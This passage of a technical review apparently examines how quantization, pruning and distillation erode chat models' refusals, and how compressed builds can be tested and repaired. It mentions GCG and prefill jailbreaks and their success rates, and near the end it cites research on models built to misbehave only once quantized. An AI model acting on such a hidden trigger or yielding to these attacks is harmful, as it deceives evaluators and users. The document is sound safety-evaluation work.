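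Medical biomarkers must meet a stricter standard. Kobayashi and colleagues report that approved spinal fluid tests are positive in 85% to 92% of people with amyloid on a brain scan and negative in 89% to 94% of those without it. To get similar figures for a model, researchers would set a cut-off on one group of builds and apply it to builds from other families, including some that had kept all their refusals. The original model's margin is the best candidate for such a trial, because it identified most of the vulnerable decisions in the reward models before compression changed them.

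## Pruned and distilled models

Most of the tests so far are designed for builds that are rounded copies of the original. A tester can still send the same prompts to a pruned or distilled model and to the original, and count the decisions that change. But the size of the damage, the noise floor and the ladder of builds all need new definitions.

### How a pruning method chooses weights

Magnitude pruning ranks weights by absolute value and removes the smallest. Wanda, short for "weights and activations", also considers how strong the input to each weight usually is. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, give its score for the weight that connects input *j* to output *i*:

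importance = |W_ij| × ‖X_j‖

Here ‖X_j‖ is the overall size of input *j* across a calibration text. A large weight gets a low score if its input is nearly always close to zero.

The usual calibration text is a sample of web pages, which contains few harmful requests. This invented example shows how that can matter for refusal:

| Weight | Absolute value | Input size, web text | Score, web text | Input size, harmful requests | Score, harmful requests |
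|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4 | 3.2 |
| B | 0.50 | 2 | 1.0 | 2 | 1.0 |
| C | 0.30 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| D | 0.10 | 3 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.3 |

If half of the weights must be removed, magnitude pruning removes C and D. Wanda calibrated on web text removes A and D, although A is the largest weight and has the most influence when a request is harmful. If calibrated on harmful requests, Wanda would keep A and remove B and D.

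The idea that refusal may depend on weights that matter little for general text comes from Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024). *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* used Wanda's scores to locate the parts of a network that are critical for safety. The idea would also explain why Chhabra and Khalili's Wanda-pruned models resisted attacks better when the calibration text consisted of refusals.

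### The size of the damage

The error E still exists for a pruned build. It equals −W for each removed weight and zero for the others, so a tester can compare its size with that of the weights, as for rounding. If the weights follow a normal distribution, magnitude pruning gives these errors:

| Share of weights removed | 10% | 20% | 50% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error relative to the weights | 2% | 7% | 27% | 47% |

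Round-to-nearest at 4 bits produces an error of about 8%, slightly more than removing the smallest fifth of the weights. Increasing the share removed from 10% to 20% nearly triples the error, because the weights in the second tenth are larger than those in the first. As with bit-widths, a tester should therefore plot lost refusals against the error.

The weight error isn't a valid way to rank pruning methods. Magnitude pruning always has the smallest possible error for a given share of weights removed, yet it can hurt the model more than other methods do. When Rath and Maliakkal removed half of the weights from Gemma 2 9B, perplexity rose from 8.9 to 54.1 with magnitude pruning but only to 13.1 with Wanda.

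Pruning also moves every removed weight towards zero, whereas rounding can move a weight in either direction. This makes it harder to justify the noise model's assumption that errors in the margin average out, so a tester should expect a systematic shift in a pruned build.

### Lost refusals at 10% and 20% sparsity

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, applied magnitude pruning to six chat models at two levels of sparsity, the share of weights set to zero. They sent each version the same 100 harmful prompts and reported how many decisions changed and how many of those changes were from refusal to compliance, which they call safety erosion. The remaining changes were new refusals.

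| Model | Lost refusals, 10% sparsity | New refusals, 10% | Lost refusals, 20% sparsity | New refusals, 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 9 | 11 | 14 | 10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 9 | 9 | 10 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| All six | 28 | 35 | 44 | 40 |

Li and colleagues see a threshold effect in Llama 3.1 8B, where erosion rose from 1% to 4% when sparsity doubled. The difference is three prompts and could easily be chance (p is at least 0.25 in McNemar's test). The weight error also nearly tripled between the two builds, so even a real fourfold rise in erosion would not be much of a threshold effect. Mistral 7B lost seven refusals at both levels. Across all six models, lost refusals rose by a little over half, less than the weight error did.

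Pruning also added new refusals, which partly offset the lost ones. At 20% sparsity, Llama 3.1 8B refused three more prompts than the original, and three of the six models refused more overall. The 8-bit builds in the same study, which can serve as a noise floor, lost 19 refusals and gained 24. Pruning 20% of the weights clearly changed more decisions than that, but the net loss was only four refusals out of 600 prompts.

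The labels are also crude. The study counted a reply as a refusal if its first 64 tokens contained any of a list of words that included "sorry", "illegal" and "dangerous". A reply that opened by calling a chemical dangerous and then explained how to make it would have counted as a refusal.

### Pruning and stereotypes

Rath and Maliakkal had far more data, but they tested for stereotyping rather than refusal. They pruned three chat models at four levels of sparsity and ran each version five times on the same 12,148 BBQ questions they had used to study quantization. The right answer to every question is "unknown". The table gives results for Wanda.

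| Model | Stereotyped answers, original | Stereotyped answers, 50% sparsity | Rise in perplexity, 50% | Stereotyped answers, 70% sparsity | Rise in perplexity, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 28.2% | 51.9% | 3.5% | 40.5% | 63% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 14.9% | 14.4% | 28% | 38.1% | 337% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.5% | 6.5% | 47% | 33.2% | 657% |

Pruning Mistral to 50% sparsity caused damage that barely raised its perplexity. The pruned model chose the stereotyped answer more than half of the time, while random guessing among the three options would have chosen it a third of the time.

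The same build shows that similar rises in perplexity can accompany different amounts of new stereotyping, depending on the kind of compression. It gave stereotyped answers to 41.1% of the questions on which the original had given none. The 4-bit build of Mistral 7B in the earlier study had a similar rise in perplexity but gave stereotyped answers to only 5.6% of such questions.

Rath and Maliakkal conclude that "smarter" pruning is more dangerous, because Wanda preserves fluency and so hides the harm. Only the Mistral results support this. In the other two models at 50% sparsity, perplexity rose a lot but stereotyping stayed the same, so a quality check would have rejected pruned models whose answers on this test had not worsened.

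Models pruned to 70% sparsity with Wanda had lost the ability to recognise that a question had no answer, rather than becoming more prejudiced. They gave stereotyped answers to 47.8% to 58.8% of the questions they had previously answered without bias. The paper presents this as new bias, but the models had mostly stopped answering "unknown" and were picking one of the two groups. When the original Gemma named a group, it chose the stereotyped one about 92% of the time. At 70% sparsity that share was 50%, as expected from random choice, and in Phi-3.5-mini it was 52%.

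Pruning fits the reserve idea better than distillation because a tester can remove weights from one model in steps. In Gemma, the share of previously unbiased answers that became stereotyped went from 0.2% to 0.3%, 1.3% and 58.8% as sparsity rose from 10% to 70%. This is close to the threshold model, but perplexity had already risen by almost half before the jump. In Mistral, the damage was hidden but built up earlier, with shares of 0.8%, 6.7%, 41.1% and 55.0%. Neither model had a long silent period followed by a sudden collapse that a quality check would miss. The mathematics scores of Cheng and colleagues' pruned Qwen model also followed the shape of the threshold model, but nobody has shown the same for refusals.

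### Pruning that makes a model safer

If some weights matter specifically for refusing, others may matter specifically for complying with harmful requests. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, looked for such weights and removed them:

1. They sent the model a range of prompts and used a classifier to sort its replies into safe and unsafe.
2. They calculated a version of Wanda's score for every weight, once on the unsafe replies and once on the safe ones, counting only the tokens of the reply.
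3. They divided the unsafe score by the safe score.
4. They removed 10% of the weights in the part of the network with the highest ratios, recalculated the scores, and repeated this until at least 3% of the weights were gone.

The weight's size appears in both scores, so it cancels in step 3. The result depends only on how much more active the weight's input is during unsafe replies than during safe ones.

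The table gives the results for the version with the most thorough search. Utility is a score out of 10 for general helpfulness.

| Model | Unsafe replies | Harmless requests refused | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, original | 22.8% | 22.7% | 8.07 |
| Mistral 7B, pruned | 1.2% | 46.0% | 7.13 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, original | 24.2% | 17.7% | 8.78 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B, pruned | 4.3% | 25.3% | 7.67 |
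| 8-bit Mistral 7B, before pruning | 20.7% | 21.0% | 8.13 |
| 8-bit Mistral 7B, after pruning | 3.8% | 41.0% | 7.13 |

After pruning, Mistral 7B gave almost no unsafe replies, but it refused nearly half of the harmless requests, twice as many as before. Much of the safety gain therefore came from refusing more requests of every kind. Si and colleagues also found that pruning lowered the probability of the first token of an unsafe reply and raised the probability of refusal wording. A positive offset in the refusal margin would produce both changes.

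The pruned model did become harder to attack. GCG, an automated attack that adds a string of odd characters to a request, succeeded 17.5% of the time, down from 53.2%. An attack that rewrites the request in natural language succeeded 21.8% of the time, down from 54.0%.

Which weights were removed mattered much more than how many. When Si and colleagues removed 3% of the weights uniformly in a single pass, 11.2% of replies were still unsafe and the utility score fell sharply to 2.70. A tester who knows only a build's sparsity therefore can't even predict whether its refusals will rise or fall.

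### What replaces damage in a distilled model

A student trained from scratch has no E. Even when a student starts as a pruned copy of its teacher, further training changes all the remaining weights, so they soon diverge from the teacher's. A tester can't say how damaged such a model is, only which of the teacher's behaviours it acquired.

Comparing the distilled student with its teacher is still useful, but a tester also needs to compare it with the student before distillation, which may have had its own safety training, and with a student that received ordinary safety training without the teacher. Otherwise, the tester can't tell whether a refusal came from the teacher, the student's earlier training or the extra training data.

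An 8-bit build also no longer makes sense as the noise baseline, because two students trained on the same data with different random seeds will already disagree on some prompts. Their rate of disagreement is a better baseline. Teacher and student may also split text into different tokens, so the tester should write prefills as text and compare the probabilities of whole opening phrases.

Distillation also has no series of bit-widths to step through. The tester can instead apply the same later damage to several students, for example by fine-tuning or quantizing all of them, and see which loses its refusals first.

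### Copying refusals from a stronger model

One way to pass on safety is to train the student on the teacher's refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sent about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages to o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. They trained three open chat models on its replies and tested them on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave an unsafe reply to 3.1% of these. The table gives the students' figures.

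| Student | Before | Trained on all replies | Trained on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training Gemma on a safer model's replies made it about four times as likely to give an unsafe reply. Qwen's smaller increase appeared again when the researchers repeated the training with other random seeds, but Llama's did not. Three larger student models, with 13, 12 and 14 billion weights, also became less safe, by 8.4, 6.8 and 0.9 points respectively.

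Zhang and colleagues suspected that the teacher's more elaborate replies were causing the loss of safety. About a third of these replies were "boundary" cases, which handle a sensitive subject carefully instead of refusing. A student may learn from them to discuss the subject without learning to be careful. After the researchers removed the boundary cases, Llama and Qwen ended up safer than they had started, and Gemma lost less than half as much safety as it had with them included.

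The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, because removing the boundary replies also left much less training data. Training on an equally small random selection of the replies would show whether the amount of data or the kind of reply made the difference. Llama still lost general ability when trained on only the simple refusals. Its score on school mathematics problems fell from 70.4% to 61.5%, compared with 62.6% after training on all the replies.

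The students were existing chat models that already refused most harmful requests, so this was distillation without compression. The loss resembles the damage that fine-tuning does to a finished model more than a failure to transfer safety behaviour from the teacher. The result still shows that a teacher's safety is not evidence that its student will be safe.

### Passing on safety from pretraining

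Developers can also teach safety earlier, during pretraining, when a model learns from its first large collection of text. Before training SafeLM, a model with 1.7 billion weights, its developers rewrote moderately unsafe documents in its web text and turned the worst into refusals or educational articles. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to pass SafeLM's safety on to ordinary models.

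They compared two kinds of distillation. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the text and the student learns to predict it. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher supplies its own probabilities for the next token at every position. With *p* as the student's probabilities and *q* as the teacher's, training reduces their divergence:

D(p‖q) = Σ p · ln(p / q)

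Suppose the student has begun to comply with a harmful request. At the next step, it assigns a 90% probability to carrying on and 10% to stopping, while the teacher assigns 20% and 80%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.8), or about 1.15, and training to reduce it pushes the student towards stopping. A student trained off-policy, on the teacher's text, would seldom practise this recovery because that text would rarely start by complying.

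All the models also received the same ordinary safety training. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which are unrelated to safety, and measured attack success before and after. Ability is the average score on four general benchmarks.

| Model (1.7 billion weights) | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, SafeLM | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4 |
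| Student with ordinary safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0 |
| Student of a teacher without safety pretraining, on-policy | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1 |
| Student of SafeLM, off-policy | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5 |
| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2 |

SafeLM's two students scored practically the same before fine-tuning, but afterwards one complied with three times as many harmful requests as the other. This is the closest match to the reserve idea in the work on distillation, because two models with equal scores could absorb very different amounts of later damage. A tester who checked the students only before fine-tuning would have had no reason to prefer either.

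The teacher's figures need caution because it scored close to chance on two of the multiple-choice benchmarks, so it may have been too weak to write a useful harmful answer. Weakness can't explain the on-policy student's result, since that student was as capable as the others.

Larger students from another model family gained less from distillation. After fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 11.9% of the time against a distilled Llama 3 8B, compared with 16.7% against the same model with ordinary safety training. The smaller student's advantage largely disappeared once a fifth of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, although the teacher remained much safer. Shang and colleagues leave pruning and quantization for future work, so nobody knows yet whether the on-policy student would also keep more of its refusals after compression.

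### Three methods on the same benchmarks

*UniComp*, by von Rad, Cao and Geiger, compares quantized, pruned and distilled versions of the same models. The distilled versions of Llama 3.1 8B, called Minitron, were pruned and then distilled, as is usual. They are about half the original's size, with either fewer layers (depth) or narrower ones (width). 2:4 pruning sets two of every four neighbouring weights to zero, a pattern that some graphics processors can exploit. It raised speed by about 70% in *UniComp*'s tests.

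The first two columns of figures are percentages of the original's score, and the last two are absolute percentages.

| Build of Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledge | Overall safety score | Refuses misuse | Resists jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 98.0 | 87.1 | 77.9 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 84.4 | 88.7 | 37.0 |
| Wanda, 50% | 83.7 | 100.7 | 77.9 | 91.0 |
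| Wanda, 2:4 | 61.1 | 95.7 | 59.5 | 91.0 |
| Minitron, width | 95.1 | 84.2 | 35.6 | 87.9 |
| Minitron, depth | 92.3 | 86.4 | 36.0 | 87.9 |

The overall safety score can obscure losses on individual tests. It averages the two right-hand columns, relative to the original model, with a third test on harmless questions that sound alarming. GPTQ and the narrower Minitron have almost the same score, but GPTQ did badly only on jailbreaks and Minitron only on plain misuse. The 2:4 build's refusal rate on misuse requests fell by 27 points, but its overall score was still 95.7.

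The Minitron students kept over 90% of the original's knowledge but lost more than half of its refusals of misuse. If the text used for distillation contained few harmful requests, the students would have had little chance to relearn refusals that pruning had removed. A wider quality check would still have shown a problem, because both students also lost at least half of the original's ability to follow instructions. The distilled build of Qwen2.5 7B, made by another method, did much better, refusing 81.2% of misuse requests compared with 91.0% for its original.

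*UniComp* reports no correlation between retained performance and safety across 17 builds (−0.04). With so few builds, a moderate correlation in either direction is still possible. The result also depends on the jailbreak test, whose automatic judge agreed with a human on only 8 of 13 replies. Some scores also look odd. Three Qwen builds made by different methods all scored exactly 35.00 on jailbreaks, and 77.85 appears for three builds across two tests.

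The judge agreed with the human on all 13 misuse replies used to check it. Ranking the builds by misuse refusals alone gives a different result from ranking them by the overall score. The correlation between misuse refusals and average performance is about 0.7 among the Llama builds and 0.8 among the Qwen builds. Builds that had lost more ability had usually also lost more refusals of plain harmful requests, with the Minitron students the main exception. This is evidence against a hidden loss.

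Distilled reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of steps before they answer, are harder to judge. *UniComp* includes two Llama models distilled from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, but reports only their mathematics scores and perplexity. In the 8-billion-weight student, AWQ lowered the mathematics score from 71.0% to 70.3%, while Wanda at 50% sparsity lowered it to 46.0%. The 70-billion-weight student lost only 7 points with Wanda. These figures show how well a student's reasoning holds up under further compression, but not whether the student refuses harmful requests. To find out, a tester would have to label the written reasoning as well as the final answer, because a model could work out harmful details in its reasoning and then decline to repeat them.

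## Choosing, repairing and releasing a compressed model

A company can easily decide whether to release a compressed build if it matches its original on every test or fails an ordinary quality check. The decision is harder if the build looks normal until the task becomes difficult, as in the invented case below.

### A build that passes the ordinary tests

A company wants to offer a 4-bit version of a chat model with 8 billion weights as a download for laptops. Before testing, it decides that the refusal rate may fall by at most 2 percentage points on plain harmful requests and 5 points under load, which here means adding a short compliant prefill. It sends the original and the 4-bit version the same 1,000 harmful requests, with and without the prefill, and 600 harmless requests.

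| | Original | 4-bit build | Gap in points (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score on general tasks | 69.5 | 69.2 | 0.3 |
| Refuses harmless requests | 6.0% | 6.2% | −0.2 |
| Refuses plain harmful requests | 97.0% | 96.4% | 0.6 (−0.2 to 1.4) |
| Refuses harmful requests under load | 78.0% | 69.0% | 9.0 (6.8 to 11.2) |

On plain requests, the build lost 16 refusals and gained 10. The whole interval is within the tolerance, so the build passes. Under load, it lost 140 and gained 50, and the whole interval is beyond the tolerance. The gap widened by 8.4 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. An 8-bit build, which the company used as a noise floor, had a gap of 0.5 points under load, so noise can't explain the result.

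### The company's options

The company could use more bits. In Kaya's two models, the shift in behaviour was roughly proportional to the rounding error, which halves with each extra bit. If the same pattern holds here, the gap under load should be about 4.5 points at 5 bits and 2.3 at 6. The company builds both versions and measures a gap of 4.6 points (2.7 to 6.5) at 5 bits, which is inconclusive, and 2.2 points (0.6 to 3.8) at 6 bits, which passes. But the 6-bit file is about a third larger than the 4-bit one, so some laptops can't run it.

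Another 4-bit format would keep the file small, but the company would have to try several because no format is safest for every model. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* likewise reports that no way of rounding the cache is safest for every model. If the company kept the best of eight formats, luck would probably have raised that format's score, so the company would need to test it again on new requests.

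Restricting the build's use makes sense if the company runs the model itself. A tool that only summarises the company's own documents will rarely receive a harmful request, and a filter can block many of those that arrive. A restriction is much weaker if users can download the model, because they can then write any prompt or prefill.

Rejection is the right choice if no version passes, or if the lost refusals concern something so dangerous that even a few failures would be unacceptable. The remaining option is to repair the 4-bit build. Repairing it keeps the file small but produces a new model that needs all the same tests.

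### Retraining on the original's replies

*Q-resafe* repairs a build after quantization by training it to prefer the original's replies to its own:

1. Send the same prompts to the original and the build. Label the original's reply "preferred" and the build's reply "rejected".
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much the weight matters for the replies, and select the highest-scoring ones.
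3. Train only the selected weights on the pairs of replies, and round the changes to the build's format.
4. Repeat the scoring at intervals, because the important weights change during training.

The training uses direct preference optimization. For each pair of replies, it compares the build's current probabilities with those it had before the repair:

r = ln [P_now(preferred) / P_before(preferred)] − ln [P_now(rejected) / P_before(rejected)]

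loss = −ln [1 / (1 + e^(−βr))]

The loss falls as *r* rises, and *r* rises when the build becomes more likely to give the original's reply and less likely to repeat its own. The constant β controls how strongly the training rewards a given change. Nobody has to label the replies by hand.

The table gives results for a 4-bit Llama 2 7B after one pass through a set of ordinary conversations. The full-precision original had an attack success rate of 0.3%.

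| Share of weights the repair could change | Attack success | Processor time (GPU hours) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | none |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 |

Selecting which weights to update mainly saved time. Ordinary preference training of a similar build cut the attack success rate to 2.4% in 3.8 hours, and *Q-resafe* reached the same rate in 1.2 hours. The repair was less complete on a lower-precision, 2-bit build, where 12.4% of attacks still succeeded.

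The starting figure of 42.2% overstates the harm from rounding. It is almost the same as the rate for a model fine-tuned with QLoRA, so the repair probably reversed a lot of damage from fine-tuning.

A fairer test compares the original, an AWQ build and a repaired build under the same random sampling. In one such setting, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 25.1% of the time against the original, 42.4% against the 4-bit AWQ build and 25.0% against the repaired one. AWQ raised the success rate by about 17 points, and the repair reversed the whole increase. But this version of the repair kept the selected weights at 16 bits and involved no retraining.

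### Keeping important weights at 16 bits

*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* uses the same idea with a different score. For safety, it is:

score = sensitivity on harmful requests − β × sensitivity on ordinary instructions

Sensitivity is the average squared gradient of the loss. The subtraction is meant to favour weights that matter more for safety than for general ability. The researchers add a similar score for fairness, keep the top 60% of weights at 16 bits and round the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The table shows the percentage of safe replies to harmful instructions in three languages.

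| Model | Version | English | Korean | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Original | 92.9 | 50.9 | 57.1 |
| | AWQ | 93.7 | 45.3 | 56.0 |
| | AWQ with protected weights | 92.5 | 54.5 | 62.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 83.3 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| | AWQ | 80.6 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| | AWQ with protected weights | 90.3 | 66.1 | 89.1 |

Restoration cannot explain the Llama results. Protecting weights can only keep what the original model had, yet the protected build gave safe replies in Korean more than four times as often as the original, so something else must have changed. The build may simply refuse more requests in those languages. The study's safety benchmarks would not show this, because none of them measures over-refusal.

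The method also saves little memory. If a share *k* of the weights stays at 16 bits and the rest are stored at 4, then:

average bits per weight = 16k + 4(1 − k)

Protecting 60% of the weights (k = 60%) gives an average of 11.2 bits per weight, not counting the scales and the record of which weights are protected. In the same study, two ordinary 8-bit methods took up less space and stayed within 4 points of the originals in all three languages. Protecting only 20% lowers the average to 6.4 bits. At that level, the compressed Llama's attack success rates on two English tests were still below the original's, but a plain 6-bit build is about the same size and much simpler to make.

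### Changing what the quantizer optimizes

Ordinary quantizers try to reproduce the original's outputs as closely as possible and treat every kind of output alike. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, add a second aim, which is to keep the build away from the base model that had no safety training:

loss = D(chat‖build) − α × D(base‖build)

D is the divergence between two models' probabilities for the next token. The first term covers the 500 tokens with the highest probability under the chat model, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and base models differ most. The method adjusts how the program rescales and rotates the weights before rounding, without changing the weights directly.

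This objective can reward a build for overshooting. Suppose that after a harmful request the chat model gives a refusing opening a probability of 90% and the base model gives it 20%. With α = 0.75, the value that Wee and colleagues chose, the loss depends on the build's probability of refusing as follows:

| Build's probability of refusing | 70% | 90% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | −0.28 | −1.02 | −2.24 |

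The loss keeps falling after the build has matched the chat model, so a tester should check for over-refusal. In practice, the effect is limited because the method can't retrain the weights and its calibration text is 128 samples of Wikipedia. But applying the second term to every token and raising α to 1 increased perplexity to 69,031.

They tested the method with both weights and activations at 4 bits, which is harsher than rounding the weights alone. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.6 at full precision, 57.5 with the best ordinary method and 60.1 with theirs, so their method recovered about half of the loss. On Qwen2 7B it recovered only 0.3 of the 2.9 points lost. Quantizing a 7-billion-weight model took 26 minutes with their method instead of 22.

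The gain for Llama is probably overstated, because the researchers chose their settings using the same benchmark, and neighbouring settings scored one or two points lower. Multiple-choice tests are also weak evidence about refusals, but Wee and colleagues report fewer successful attacks on their Qwen build than on builds made with other methods.

*Q-realign* works directly on the activations instead. At each layer, it preserves the activations for harmless requests and pushes those for harmful requests away from them. A tester would still have to count refusals, since Kadadekar's dangerous builds kept almost the same refusal direction as their originals.

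### Strengthening refusals before compression

A developer could also give a model more reserve before anyone compresses it. Rath and Maliakkal propose simulating rounding errors during safety training, so that the model learns to behave safely despite them. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested a related idea. They define a model's fragility as the average rise in its safety loss when they add random noise to its weights, and they train the model to reduce that rise.

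They began with 100 steps of ordinary safety training. Then they disturbed one layer at a time, with noise and with quantization, to find the layers where damage hurt safety most. Finally, they refined those layers by moving the weights θ a small distance β in a random direction *v*, then the same distance in the opposite direction, and comparing the loss *f* at the two points:

estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] / (2β) × v

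Following this estimate lowers the average loss in a region around the weights instead of the loss at a single point. The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B, as labelled by Llama Guard 3.

| | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | 4-bit weights and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 8.3% | 18.3% | 37.0% |
| After more safety training | 5.7% | 8.3% | 25.0% |
| After refinement as well | 5.7% | 7.3% | 17.7% |

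Refinement made no difference at 16 bits, but the refined model lost less safety under heavy quantization. Extra reserve should produce this pattern, and a test at 16 bits would have missed it. When only the weights were rounded, however, nearly all of the improvement came from the additional safety training. With a second classifier, refinement showed no benefit in that case and a smaller one, from 14.7% to 12.3%, when activations were rounded too.

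Ten steps of refinement also worked better than ten more steps of ordinary training, so the benefit didn't come just from training for longer. Refinement added about 13% to the training time. Liu and colleagues found that general ability barely changed, but they didn't measure over-refusal.

### Whether a repair restores margin

A repaired build can regain its refusal rate without regaining its reserve. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals that harmless fine-tuning had weakened. For one version of Llama 3.1 8B, starting each reply with "I'm sorry" cut the attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1%. The paper concludes that refusal is partly a shallow mechanism near the model's output. A repair that fixed only this mechanism would do well on plain requests but could still fail after a compliant prefill.

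Refusal margins can show whether a repair has restored the difference between harmful and harmless requests or has just made the build refuse more. In this invented example, compression halves every margin. One repair adds 1.5 to each halved margin, while another restores the original values.

| | Average margin, harmful requests | Average margin, harmless requests | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 |
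| Compressed build | 1.5 | −1.5 | 3.0 |
| Repaired by shifting | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| Repaired by restoring | 3.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 |

Both repairs restore the margin on harmful requests to 3, so testing only harmful requests can't distinguish them. The shifted build would also refuse about half of the harmless requests.

The tester should also use a load that was not used in the repair, and then apply the same further damage to the repaired build and the original. Fine-tuning both on harmless data would work, since Shang and colleagues used it to distinguish two student models with equal scores.

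The company in the invented case retrains its 4-bit build on the original model's replies, including replies to prefilled requests. It then compares the repaired build with the 6-bit build, adding Korean requests as a new load.

| Gap to the original (points) | 4-bit | 4-bit, repaired | 6-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 0.6 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| Prefilled requests | 9.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
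| Korean requests | 8.0 | 7.2 | 1.9 |
| Rise in refusals of harmless requests | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.1 |

The repair worked on the kind of request used in its training but barely worked on the new kind, and it made the build refuse more harmless requests. If the company had tested only prefilled requests, it would have preferred the repaired build. The company releases the 6-bit build and tells users with less memory to choose a smaller model, which it has tested separately.

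### Developers, converters and hosts

The company that tests a model is often not the one that compresses or runs it. The developer has the original model, its safety tests and the means to strengthen the model before release. A third party who publishes a compressed build chooses the format and the calibration text. The host that runs the build for users chooses the software, the chat template and the precision of the cache. Any of the three can change how often the model refuses.

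Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* that "an evaluation is only valid for the artifact it was run on". Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly rely on evaluations, but a developer can evaluate a model at full precision and then release a compressed build. Ferrara wants evaluators to state the precision and configuration they tested, and to include open-ended writing in several languages in safety tests.

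The article overstates part of its evidence. It says precision labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but in the underlying study, Ferrara gives that range as the factor by which quantization often shrinks a model. Ferrara's measurements show that labels overstate compression, since a "4-bit" build used 5.2 bits per weight and a "2-bit" build used 2.8. The study also didn't establish that stereotyping increases with compression. Neither problem weakens the case for naming the configuration, because an inaccurate label doesn't identify what the evaluators tested.

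Ferrara notes that two identical files can run at different precision, depending on the low-level routines the host uses, so even the exact file doesn't fully describe a compressed model. A useful record would therefore include the measured bits per weight, the software version, the chat template and the cache format.

Published information falls well short of this. According to Ferrara, reports on heavily quantized builds tend to cover retained capability more than safety or bias. Singh's audit of claims that builds match their originals found that there was usually too little evidence to check even the claims about quality.

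Deliberate tampering is another reason to test the compressed build itself. Research cited in *Jagged Robustness* (2026) shows that an attacker can design a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once quantized, so testing only the original would miss the problem.

### What the EU's rules require

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain who counts as a provider. According to the Commission's summary, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or certain other media. Providers of the most advanced models, those with "systemic risks", must also assess and reduce those risks.

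A compressed copy usually remains a general-purpose model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the computing power counted for a quantized or distilled version must include what went into the original. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a copy made by the original developer belongs to the same model's lifecycle, and the developer's existing duties continue.

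The rules are much lighter for anyone else. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. Even then, its duties cover only the modification.

Quantization uses far less computation than that limit allows. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, training a model with 8 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, so the limit, a third of that, is 2.4 × 10²³. Wee and colleagues' method ran for 26 minutes on a processor capable of about 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so it used at most 5 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about one 500,000th of the limit.

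A volunteer who publishes a 2-bit build therefore has no duty as a model provider to check whether it still refuses harmful requests, though this may be arguable in serious cases. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* says the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, with computing power as an indicative criterion. Computing power is a poor indicator of the risk from compression, because rounding can greatly change a model's behaviour with almost no computation.

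### The case against retesting every build

Testing every build would be expensive. The company in the invented case used 2,600 requests per build, and a judge had to label every reply. A volunteer who converts 50 models into 20 formats each would need 2.6 million labelled replies to run the same test. Many volunteers would stop publishing, and people with cheap hardware would have fewer models to choose from.

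Much of that effort would also find no problems. Kadadekar rejected none of the 16 GGUF builds at Q5_K_M and above, and most 8-bit builds in other studies behaved almost like their originals. These results are good evidence for checking such builds less thoroughly, but not for skipping the check. Zero rejections among 16 independent builds would still be compatible with a true rejection rate of up to 17%, and these builds came from only six models.

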